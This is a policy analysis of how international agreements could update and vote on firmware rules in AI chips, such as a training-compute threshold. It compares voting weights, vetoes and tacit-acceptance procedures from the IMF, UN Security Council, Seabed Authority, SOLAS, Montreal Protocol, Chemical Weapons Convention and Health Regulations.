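Dalrymple favors formal verification, which means mathematically proving that code meets a specification. He cites HACMS, a 2013–2017 project by the US military research agency DARPA, as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs. But a proof cannot show that the specification matches the treaty. For example, a counter that includes practice problems and one that leaves them out could both pass verification.

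### When the text and the code disagree

If a chip blocks a run that the agreement's text allows, the run stays blocked until someone replaces the code. Members could agree that the code also prevails legally. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) describes the "code is law" principle, popularized by the blockchain platform Ethereum, under which the parties to an automated contract accept that its public code prevails in a dispute. *When logic lays down the law* raises the possibility of making an algorithm the official law. Users would know exactly what the rules were, but every bug would become part of the agreement.

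A 2021 New Zealand study argued that coded rules should remain subordinate to legislation. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) reports that the study warned that enacting code could undermine the separation of powers. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes pairing the code with a text that keeps its ordinary legal meaning.

When members correct the code for a chip rule, the rule's text should probably prevail, but users who relied on the signed code in good faith should not be punished. This exemption protects honest users from programmers' mistakes, but it also gives a state that discovers a loophole a reason to use it quietly until others notice.

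Someone must decide when the code doesn't match the rule it implements. Aarne and Petrie expect regular patches to keep the firmware faithful to the "spirit" of the agreed rules. If a patch needs fewer signatures than a new rule, a majority could pass off a change of policy as a bug fix. An independent panel could rule on what the written rules mean, but it would still need the approvers to sign the correction.

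Scher and colleagues give disputes to the Executive Council. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify its position. The accuser can then take the matter to the Council. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

### What must be public

Users need to know a rule to follow or challenge it, and the simplest way to distribute an update is to publish the signed file. But publishing it also helps people evade some checks. If a chip scans for suspicious patterns, a developer with a copy of the scanner can keep altering a forbidden job until it passes.

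Keeping the scanner secret would make such evasion riskier, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to hide it from states, and impossible under some agreements that depend on openness. They suggest updating the scanner periodically and rechecking old usage logs with each new version, so that a developer who fooled the first version could never be sure of escaping detection.

Dalrymple proposes disclosing the policies while keeping some evaluation data confidential. Owners could then trust that their chips would refuse work only under a disclosed policy, and that no authority had a secret way to shut them down. Under the example rule, the threshold, the pass mark and the code that runs the safety test would be public, but the test questions would stay secret because a developer who had them could train a model to pass.

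However, keeping the test questions secret can hide a policy. If the questions happened to cover a language that one country's models handle badly, that country's developers might keep failing the test without being able to show that it was biased. The approvers could reduce this risk by including a hash of the questions in the signed ruleset, so that nobody could give rivals a different test. Their experts could also inspect the questions before the approvers sign, although any expert might leak them to laboratories at home.

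Alternatively, each approver could write part of the test, see only that part, and publish it once the test is retired. If five approvers contributed equally, a developer with help from its own government would know only a fifth of the questions in advance.

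## Votes, weights and vetoes

After review, each approver decides whether to sign the file, and the chips need a rule for whether the signatures are sufficient. The rule could require every approver to sign, count all states equally, give some states more votes than others, or require two different majorities at once. The processor can handle any of these. For weighted votes, it adds each signer's weight to the total instead of adding one. For a double majority, it keeps two totals and waits until both reach their targets. The weights would be stored in the chip's memory beside the public keys, so changing them is as dangerous as removing an approver.

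### Unanimity among a few approvers

Aarne and Petrie base their analysis on a small group of major states or blocs that must all sign, mainly to protect against abuse. If any approver can refuse, a rule passes only when all of them think the risk is real, and no faction can use the chips for its own political ends. A larger and more diverse group gives stronger protection.

Requiring unanimity also makes new restrictions harder to pass, because the most risk-tolerant approver sets the level of safety for everyone. Suppose the threshold in the example rule is 10^25 FLOP, and each of five approvers has a lowest threshold it would accept. A would accept 10^24, B 3 × 10^24, C 5 × 10^24 and D 8 × 10^24, while E wants no cut. Under unanimity the threshold stays at 10^25. If only four signatures were required, the approvers could lower it to 8 × 10^24, and with three they could lower it to 5 ×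 10^24.

The argument reverses when members want to loosen a rule. If the chips started with a threshold of 10^24, the most cautious approver could keep it there. Under unanimity, any approver can block a change to the rule in force, so a state should care as much about the initial ruleset as about the voting rule. Aarne and Petrie's version of the argument assumes that the initial rules are permissive, which is reasonable for an agreement whose members begin with unrestricted chips.

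Larger groups are also slower. If each approver independently had an 80 percent chance of supporting a change, a group of five would agree unanimously 33 percent of the time and a group of ten only 11 percent. At least four of the five would agree 74 percent of the time. Governments influence one another, so these figures probably exaggerate the difference.

The collective seat that Aarne and Petrie propose for smaller states would need its own voting rule, which they do not specify. If 30 states shared a seat and needed a two-thirds majority to sign a change, 11 of them could block it even if the other 19 and every major power supported it. Under a simple majority rule, it would take 15 states to block a change.

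### How many votes it takes to block a change

The main alternative is to let a supermajority of member states decide. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to resist this unless it has enough votes to block a change alone, because the others could otherwise join together to outvote it. They therefore think each major state would bargain for a veto, whether formal or de facto.

If a change needs *k* of *n* votes to pass, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. The paper's appendix gives the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. For example, if a change needs seven of ten votes, a state with three votes can't block it alone, because the other seven are enough to pass it. The state would need four votes.

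Giving states vetoes this way can leave other members with no influence. Suppose two major states have four of the ten votes each, and two smaller states have one each. The major states can pass anything together, and nothing can pass without both of them. The smaller states' votes never affect the result, so the system amounts to unanimity between two states. The members could give a third major state a veto by raising *k* to eight and giving each of the three major states three votes, but the one remaining vote would still never affect the result.

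Equal voting avoids this but gives no large state a veto. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had one vote and changes needed two-thirds, 129 states could pass a change and 65 could block it. The 129 least populous members have less than a tenth of the world's people and few AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, which leaves 18 percent for everyone else. States without chips would still suffer from an AI disaster, so they have a fair claim to a vote. But the United States and China would have little reason to build chips whose rules other states could change over their objections.

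### How votes turn into power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularized in the 1960s, measures how often a member's vote is decisive. A member is decisive in a group that has enough votes to pass a change but would fall short without that member. The member's index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these counts for all members.

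Suppose A has 40 votes, B has 30, C has 20 and D has 10, and a change needs 70.

| Group that can pass a change | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, B, C | 90 | A, B |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A |

A is decisive five times, B three times, and C and D once each, which gives them power shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent. C has twice as many votes as D but no more power, because each is decisive only when both vote with A and without B.

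If a change needs 85 votes, only A, B and C together or all four members can pass it. A, B and C are each decisive in both groups, so each has a veto and a third of the power. D has no power, even though it has a tenth of the votes.

A double majority would help D. If a change needed both 70 votes and the support of at least three members, A and B could no longer pass it by themselves, and D would be decisive whenever it was one of exactly three supporters. The table compares this rule with several others.

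| Requirement | A | B | C | D | Groups able to pass a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 42% | 25% | 25% | 8% | 7 |
| 70 votes | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| 70 votes and three members | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| 85 votes | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 2 |
| 100 votes | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

D's power rises, disappears and then returns as the required vote increases, so a small state cannot assume that a higher threshold protects it. A large power share also doesn't mean that a member can get much done. When 100 votes are required, D is as powerful as A, but only because any of the four members can block any proposal. The index also treats every group as equally likely, although allies usually vote together.

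### What the weights could measure

Weighting votes by where AI chips are located would reflect which countries can do the most damage, but the votes would be very unevenly distributed. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States could pass a change by itself if changes needed 70 percent of the votes. If they needed 85 percent, the United States could block a change, but China, with 10 percent of the votes, could not. China would have a veto only if changes needed more than 90 percent.

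The result also depends on the unit of measurement. According to data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or 5.5 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by the electricity the chips draw, which favors countries with less efficient chips. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power, and Beijing would have to admit to having these chips to claim votes for them.

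A company based in one country may build its data centers in another, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. An American company's chips in the Gulf could therefore earn votes for either the United States or the host country. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes of their own. If companies voted according to the chips they own, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle could together outvote everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the five held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

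A shift of eight points in less than two years would quickly make fixed weights obsolete, and the next shift is hard to predict. Europe 2031 assumes that China will have about 15 percent of computing power by 2031. But Epoch AI expects the output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to fall from less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Members could recalculate the weights every year from a chip registry, but that would give states more votes for building the large clusters the agreement was meant to control.

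Weights based on chip production would favor the places that can cut off supply: Taiwan, the Netherlands, and South Korea, where two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are based. The members would have to decide how much each stage of production counts. If chip design counted for most of the weight, the United States would get the largest share because of Nvidia.

Taiwan would be hard to fit into such a system. A formula that weights votes by chip production could give it one of the largest votes, but China would not accept its government as a signatory. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that Taiwan belongs to neither the International Monetary Fund (IMF) nor the World Bank. It is a member of the Asian Development Bank, which has called it "Taipei, China" since China joined in 1986, over Taiwan's objections.

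Population changes slowly and is hard to manipulate, but weighting votes by population would give India and China about a sixth of the votes each and the United States about 4 percent. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that while it hosts most of the chips. Weighting votes by financial contributions would favor rich states, and members would have to decide whether a state could buy more votes by offering more money, a question the IMF has struggled with for decades.

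### The IMF's 85 percent majority

The IMF lends to governments in financial difficulty. Each member has a quota, based broadly on the size of its economy, that determines both its contribution and most of its votes. Members also share 5.502 percent of the total votes equally, as "basic votes", according to an amendment reproduced by the Parliament of Australia. These slightly increase the smallest members' share of the votes. Ethiopia, for example, has 0.06 percent of the quotas and 0.09 percent of the votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*.

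Most everyday IMF decisions, such as approving a loan program, need half the votes, but major ones need 85 percent. The Congressional Research Service puts the US share at 16.49 percent, enough for the United States to block a major decision alone. Japan and China have the next largest quotas, at 6.47 and 6.40 percent, according to figures in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). On the same figures, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold 14.82 percent, just too little to block a change that needs 85 percent.

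The IMF's original articles, printed in the United States Statutes at Large, required only four-fifths of the votes to change quotas. Under that rule, a veto took more than 20 percent of the votes, which the United States no longer has. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has let its voting share fall to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto. A state can therefore give up votes and keep its veto, provided the required majority is high enough.

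Members have found it very hard to change the weights. In 2010 they agreed to move voting power toward emerging economies and to reform the IMF's board. The board reform needed a double majority of three-fifths of the members and 85 percent of the votes, and the new quotas could not take effect until it passed. Congress did not approve the package until December 2015. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) lists 149 of 189 members as having accepted the reform by 21 January 2016, so Montanino (2015) exaggerates in *Here's Why Congress' Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important* by writing that every country except the United States had ratified the package when Congress approved it. The 149 members held 94.04 percent of the votes, but without the United States they would have held less than 78 percent, which is below the 85 percent required.

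The reform took effect in January 2016 and moved more than 6 percent of quota shares, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective*. Quota shares still did not keep up with changes in the world economy. China's share of global output rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, nearly three times its present quota share. The Congressional Research Service says many observers see China's frustration as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016. China has 26.4 percent of the votes at that bank, and the United States is not a member.

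Another realignment would threaten the US veto. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* calculates that applying the existing quota formula, agreed in 2008, to newer data would raise China's share by over seven percentage points and cut the US share by about two and a half. That would leave the United States with about 14 percent, too little to block a change alone. In December 2023 members instead agreed to raise all quotas by half, which left voting shares unchanged, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*.

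At the same time, the governors asked for possible approaches to realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025, according to the IMF. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) published principles to guide the talks. Members still disagreed about the existing formula and had not developed a new one. Under the principles, reform should be gradual and should avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

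Even the increase that left voting shares unchanged stalled. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of the quotas had consented, but the increase needed 85 percent and the United States had not agreed. The United States still had not consented the following April, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. By late August, the IMF's board had extended the deadline to 15 November 2026. Extensions need only a simple majority of the board, so a majority could keep the proposal open indefinitely without being able to put it into effect.

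Chip weights would become outdated much faster than IMF quotas, so a similar veto would do more harm. Members could make the initial weights expire after, say, five years, with equal votes replacing them unless all members agreed on new weights. Overrepresented states would then have a reason to negotiate, although they would probably refuse to sign such a clause.

### Chambers in the Seabed Authority

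The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor outside national waters, protects groups of states instead of individual ones. A 1994 agreement divides most of its 36-member Council into four chambers. Three have four seats each, one for major consumers or importers of the minerals, one for major investors in seabed mining, and one for major exporters of the same minerals mined on land. The developing states among the other 24 members form the fourth.

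The Council first seeks consensus. If that fails, most important decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three investor states can therefore stop a decision, but no state can do so alone. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals uses a related system, with separate majorities of developing and developed countries.

A chip agreement could have chambers for states that make chips, states that host large data centers, and everyone else. The processor would store a chamber label beside each public key. It could check only signatures, so a rule of "no majority against" in a chamber of four would have to become "at least two signatures". Chambers would adapt to change better than fixed weights. The Seabed Authority chooses the investors' chamber from the eight largest investors at the time of each election, so a new investor can win a seat without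 an amendment to the treaty.

The same chambers can also make a proposal hard to reject. When the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan takes effect. Under a similar rule for chips, a technical secretariat could get a patch adopted with the support of only one chamber.

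The Authority's record is discouraging for rules that must change quickly. Its Council must adopt mining regulations by consensus, and it missed a July 2023 deadline for rules on commercial extraction. The 1994 agreement also reserved a voting seat in the consumers' chamber for the United States, the state that the other members most wanted to join, but the United States has never ratified the underlying convention.

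### Permanent vetoes in the Security Council

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) and ten elected ones. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. If an abstention counts as a vote against, each permanent member has 16.7 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index and each elected member has 1.7 percent. An elected member's vote is decisive only when all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members support the decision.

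In practice, a permanent member of the UN Security Council can abstain without blocking a decision. This lets a government tolerate a measure it does not want to endorse. A chip that requires every approver's signature does not allow abstention, because silence counts as refusal. Designers could allow it by letting an approver sign a statement that it does not object. For example, the chip would accept an update with approvals from three of five approvers and statements of no objection from the other two. Approvers would be more likely to let a rule pass if they did not have to endorse it.

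Permanent members of the UN Security Council have used the veto to protect themselves. In February 2022 Russia blocked a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement measures.

The five permanent members can also block any attempt to remove their veto, because amending the Charter requires all of them to ratify the change. They have accepted only one change to the Council's size, the addition of four elected seats, which the General Assembly approved in 1963. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified it by 1965. The change reduced their share of the seats but didn't affect their vetoes. No state has since gained or lost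 a permanent veto, although the People's Republic of China took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet Union's in 1991.

### Rules aimed at one state

A coalition with enough signatures could use a common ruleset against one member. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that throttles a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. The motive might be a political quarrel or a wish to force a leading developer to share its technology. The coalition could do this without naming its target, for example by halving the speed of every chip that lacks a certain security feature, knowing that only one country's chips lack it. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that rules are neutral.

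If four of five approvers must sign a rule, the state it targets needs one ally to block it. With ten equal votes and a requirement of seven, it needs three. With a veto, it needs none, but a state that is far ahead in AI could then block every rule that would restrain it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people would therefore want a supermajority to be able to bind a single state, as a check on concentrated power. They suggest that states might accept this if they were unsure which of them would be bound.

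That uncertainty hardly exists today. The United States has 72 percent of AI computing power, so everyone can guess that such a supermajority would restrain it most often. The check would be most valuable against the country with the greatest lead, which has the least reason to agree to it. The coalition could also concentrate power in its own hands, since it would control the leading state's machines as well as its own.

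Members could require a state's consent to any rule that mainly affects its chips. This would help protect a country whose unusual chips made it easy to target. But most limits on large training runs would mainly affect the United States, which could then veto them.

For operating licenses, Aarne and Petrie suggest a protection that does not depend on a veto. A chip could keep working with a license from any one of several major states, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. This would not protect against a throttling rule in the common ruleset, because the chips would apply that rule however many licenses they had.

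A veto also offers little protection if other members can easily suspend it. The IMF requires 85 percent of the votes to expel a member, but only 70 percent to suspend the voting rights of one that persistently breaks its obligations. The United States can block an expulsion alone but needs allies to block a suspension. If a chip agreement similarly made suspension easier than expulsion, a coalition could accuse a rival of cheating, suspend its key and then pass the rule that the rival would have vetoed.

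A leading state might still agree to be outvoted if it can calculate the most it could lose. For example, the United States and China could let a supermajority move the training threshold between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while each kept a veto over new code, rules that target particular types of chip, and the list of approvers. Other states could then halve the threshold without the leading state's consent, but they could not throttle its chips.

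## How treaties update technical annexes without ratification

Several existing treaties let a majority of governments change technical rules while the main obligations stay hard to alter. An ordinary amendment is slow because each government has to accept it formally, often after a vote in parliament, and even a government that supports the change may take years to accept it. Under tacit acceptance, a change binds members unless enough of them object by a deadline, so a government that does not respond no longer delays it. Some procedures also bind the members who objected.

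The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, long struggled to amend its conventions through formal acceptance. Its early conventions usually needed two-thirds of their members to accept an amendment. The IMO's *Conventions* explains that this was normally more governments than it had taken to bring the convention into force. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. In 1974 governments had to write a new convention incorporating all six.

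Even uncontroversial changes could take many years to come into force. In 1991 IMO members agreed to give formal status to their Facilitation Committee, which works on port paperwork. The change took effect 17 years later, in December 2008, according to *Amendments to the IMO Convention* on i-law, a maritime law database. i-law's *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* lists changes to the rules on how heavily ships may be loaded as "not yet in force".

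### Tacit acceptance for ship safety

Lawyers generally regard the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation as the first multilateral treaty with tacit acceptance, according to Marciniak (2022), in *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*. The 1974 SOLAS convention uses it for most of its annex, which contains the technical rules on matters such as ship construction and lifeboats. Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life*, sets out the steps:

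1. A government proposes a change, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee, expanded to include every SOLAS government, adopts the change by two-thirds of those present and voting. At least a third of the governments must be present.
3. Governments then have two years to object. The committee can set a different period by a two-thirds vote, but not less than one year.
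4. The change fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.
5. Otherwise, it takes effect six months later for every government that has not objected.

A government that doesn't object can exempt itself for up to a year if it notifies the IMO before the change takes effect. Changes to the convention's articles and the first chapter of its annex still need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the governments, and they bind only the governments that accept them.

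The IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. For example, a resolution published by the UK government (2020) gave governments until 1 July 2015 to object to new rules on life-saving equipment, which were to apply from 1 January 2016. The 2004 SOLAS amendments took slightly more than two years, from 20 May 2004 to 1 July 2006. Two years is a long time in AI, but earlier amendments of this kind had never taken effect.

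The tonnage test protects governments with large fleets, because a rule they all reject would leave much of world shipping uncovered. If the test used AI computing power instead of tonnage, the United States, which has 72 percent of that power, could block any change alone.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment tightens the timetable for a chemical already listed, or corrects the figure for how much damage it does. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

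The protocol's secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, and even those that voted against it cannot opt out. It takes effect six months after the depositary (the official who keeps the treaty and notifies its members) circulates it, unless the parties choose another date.

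The original protocol's second test required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest consumers could together block an adjustment. *The London Amendment (1990)*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, replaced that test with the two separate majorities. This gave developing countries, which consumed much less, the power to block a change as a group. As an amendment, the new rule needed ratification, and it took effect on 10 August 1992, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

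Governments at the London meeting agreed both the amendment and a set of adjustments on 29 June 1990, which makes it a good comparison of the two procedures. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, after 251 days, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect after 773 days, and only for the states that had ratified it.

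UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Some were major. The 1987 text would only have halved chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) consumption by the end of the 1990s. The adjusted text required most developed countries to cut consumption to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from essential uses. This is good evidence that governments will let a treaty body make costly decisions by a quick procedure, but weaker evidence that an outvoted state would comply, since the parties must exhaust their efforts at consensus before they vote.

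The date adjustments take effect also depends on how quickly the depositary notifies the parties. The parties adopted the 2018 adjustments by 9 November, and the United Nations notified them on 21 December (*Adoption of Adjustments*, 2018), so the adjustments took effect six months later, on 21 June 2019. The 1992 adjustments, adopted in November, did not take effect until 22 September 1993, about four months later than they could have.

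### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Novichok

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits all chemical weapons, and its schedules list particular chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Under Article XV, any member can block an ordinary amendment by voting against it at a special conference. The amendment also needs votes from a majority of all members, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it.

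The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes, including all changes to its lists of chemicals. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If no member objects within another 90 days, the recommendation becomes the decision. A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference, where every member has a vote. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, it can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. An approved change binds all members, normally 180 days after the Director-General notifies them.

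The drafters excluded some technical provisions from this procedure, including those on challenge inspections, which one member can demand at another's facilities. Members of a chip agreement could similarly make a compute threshold easier to change than the rules on inspecting data centers.

Members first used the procedure to change the schedules of chemicals after an attack in Britain. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed. A second exposure nearby in June led to a death. OPCW tests confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not in the schedules.

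The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. Their proposal went through these steps, with dates from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019):

| Step | Time allowed | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states submit the proposal | None set | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
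| Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Council recommends adoption | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia objects | 90 days from recommendation | 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| Conference adopts the change | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| Director-General notifies members | None set | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
| Change takes effect | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

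Russia had submitted a rival proposal in November 2018 to add five families of chemicals. Both proposals covered the chemical used in Salisbury. According to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), many members accepted four of the Russian families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for listing. The Council voted on the Russian proposal on 25 February 2019 and did not adopt it. On 9 April Russia objected to the Council's decision on the other proposal, and Burundi objected to the Council's decision on the Russian one.

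The four sponsoring governments then held talks with help from OPCW staff, as the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records, and Russia submitted a modified version in September. The Conference adopted both proposals on the same day. Both passed by consensus and needed no ratification, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia dropped its opposition after other states accepted its alternative.

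Without an objection, the first proposal could have taken effect in about 360 days instead of 600. Objecting could not exempt Russia from the change, and two-thirds of the Conference could have outvoted it. But the delay gave Russia time to revive its own proposal and both sides time to find a version everyone would accept. An eight-month delay may be worthwhile if it leads to negotiation and the members will have to cooperate on enforcement afterward.

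During those months, using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the convention prohibits using any toxic chemical to harm people. The listing added declaration and inspection requirements. A chip rule would have no such general prohibition to back it up. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a run half that size turns out to be dangerous, the chips will allow it until the new rule is in force.

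### Opting out of the Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations set out what governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) must do about disease outbreaks and other threats that could cross borders. WHO's members adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, after negotiations that had nearly collapsed. The amendments created a category of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for the most serious crises.

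According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, WHO's Director-General notified governments of amendments to the International Health Regulations on 19 September 2024. Governments had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or enter reservations to parts of them. WHO announced in *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) that the amendments had taken effect on 19 September 2025, 475 days after adoption. Of the Regulations' 196 states parties, those that had not responded were bound without ratifying the amendments.

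The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July, a day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Italy also rejected them, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. The South Centre (2025), a research body set up by developing countries, says a few other states did too, mainly to assert control over their own health policies.

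The South Centre contrasts the amendments with WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which cannot take effect until enough states ratify it. Tacit acceptance let the amendments take effect without the United States, but could not bind it to them. If an AI agreement used the same procedure, the country with the most computing power could remain outside a new limit.

### Applying the four procedures to the example rule

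The four procedures differ most in what an objection does:

| Procedure | Who proposes | Majority | Objection rule | Delay | Does it bind an objector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS annex | Any member government | Two-thirds of those voting | Fails if over a third of governments, or owners of half the tonnage, object | At least 18 months after adoption | No |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Any party | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups | None after the vote | 6 months from notification | Yes |
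| Chemical Weapons Convention annex | Any member | Council recommendation, or Conference decision after an objection | One objection within 90 days sends it to the Conference | 180 days from notification | Yes |
| Health Regulations | Any state party or the Director-General | Health Assembly decision, by consensus in 2024 | Each state can reject or enter reservations within 10 months | 12 months from notification | No |

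Suppose an agreement has five approvers, A to E, and one proposes cutting the training threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A, B, C and D support the cut, and E opposes it. The next table shows the number of days from the proposal to a valid change, assuming that meetings take place as soon as the rules allow and officials send notices immediately. The Health Regulations figure includes the four months' notice that their Article 55 requires before a vote.

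| Procedure | Nobody objects | E objects |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS | 730 days | 730 days, but E is exempt |
| Montreal Protocol | 365 days | 365 days, including E |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 270 to 360 days | About 600 days at the pace of the Novichok case, including E |
| Health Regulations | About 490 days | About 490 days, but E is exempt |

Under the SOLAS rule, E needs one other member to object to stop the change, since more than a third of five members means at least two. If the members replaced tonnage with computing power and E had half of the total, E could stop it alone. Under the Montreal rule, the result depends on how the members are grouped. If D and E were the only members of one group, E could block the cut, because a majority of that group would require both votes.

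With 4-of-5 approval, a chip would accept the new threshold as soon as it received the file with the fourth signature, perhaps a few days after the approvers finished their review. Most of the 730 days under SOLAS come after the vote, when governments can object, pass laws and prepare their industries. A chip agreement could shorten the period after the vote considerably, because chips could enforce the new rule without a law in each country. Shortening the notice before the vote would be riskier, since approvers need that time to examine the code.

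For the example rule, the Montreal procedure is the best model. It is quick, it binds everyone, and its double majority protects groups from being outvoted. Those same features would make it the hardest procedure to get E to accept, and E might demand a right to opt out as a condition of joining.

### Teaching a chip to count silence

Chips can't easily apply tacit acceptance themselves. Suppose a chip accepts an update if three of five approvers have signed it, 90 days have passed, and fewer than two approvers have objected. An owner who controls which messages the chip receives could get a looser rule accepted by delivering the three signatures and withholding the objections. To enforce the 90-day wait, the chip would also need a clock that the owner could not move forward.

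One remedy is to have a depositary sign a certificate after the deadline, stating that too few approvers objected to block the change. The chip would require that signature as well as the other three. But the depositary could then block a change by doing nothing, or push one through by ignoring objections. Governments can dispute a treaty depositary's mistake by producing their letters before they act on the result, whereas chips might load an update before governments could dispute a false certificate. Requiring certificates from several depositaries would reduce the risk of a false one, but would give more bodies the power to delay.

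Keeping tacit acceptance among the governments would be simpler. They could promise in the treaty to sign any change that survived the objection period, and the chips would count signatures as usual. A government that missed the deadline to object might still refuse to sign, but with 4-of-5 approval, one refusal would not block the change. Two refusals would block it, and the other members would have to respond politically, as they would to any other treaty breach.

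### When a change takes effect

When a SOLAS amendment takes effect, each government still has to apply it to its own ships and set the penalties, because the IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. Officials in foreign ports can detain an unsafe ship. A government that applies the amendment late has broken its obligations, but its ships may keep sailing in the meantime.

The Montreal Protocol explicitly allows delay. The London Amendment let developing countries with low consumption postpone the controls for ten years. If one of these countries could not comply because promised money or technology had not arrived, it could report this, and proceedings against it would be suspended until the parties met to consider the matter.

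A chip that has loaded a lower threshold applies it at once. If a training run has already used 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the limit falls to 5 × 10^24, the chips will block the rest of the run, and the developer may lose weeks of work even though nobody has judged that run to be dangerous. An error in the new file would take effect just as quickly, whereas governments that noticed a mistake in a treaty annex could wait to apply it until they had agreed on a correction.

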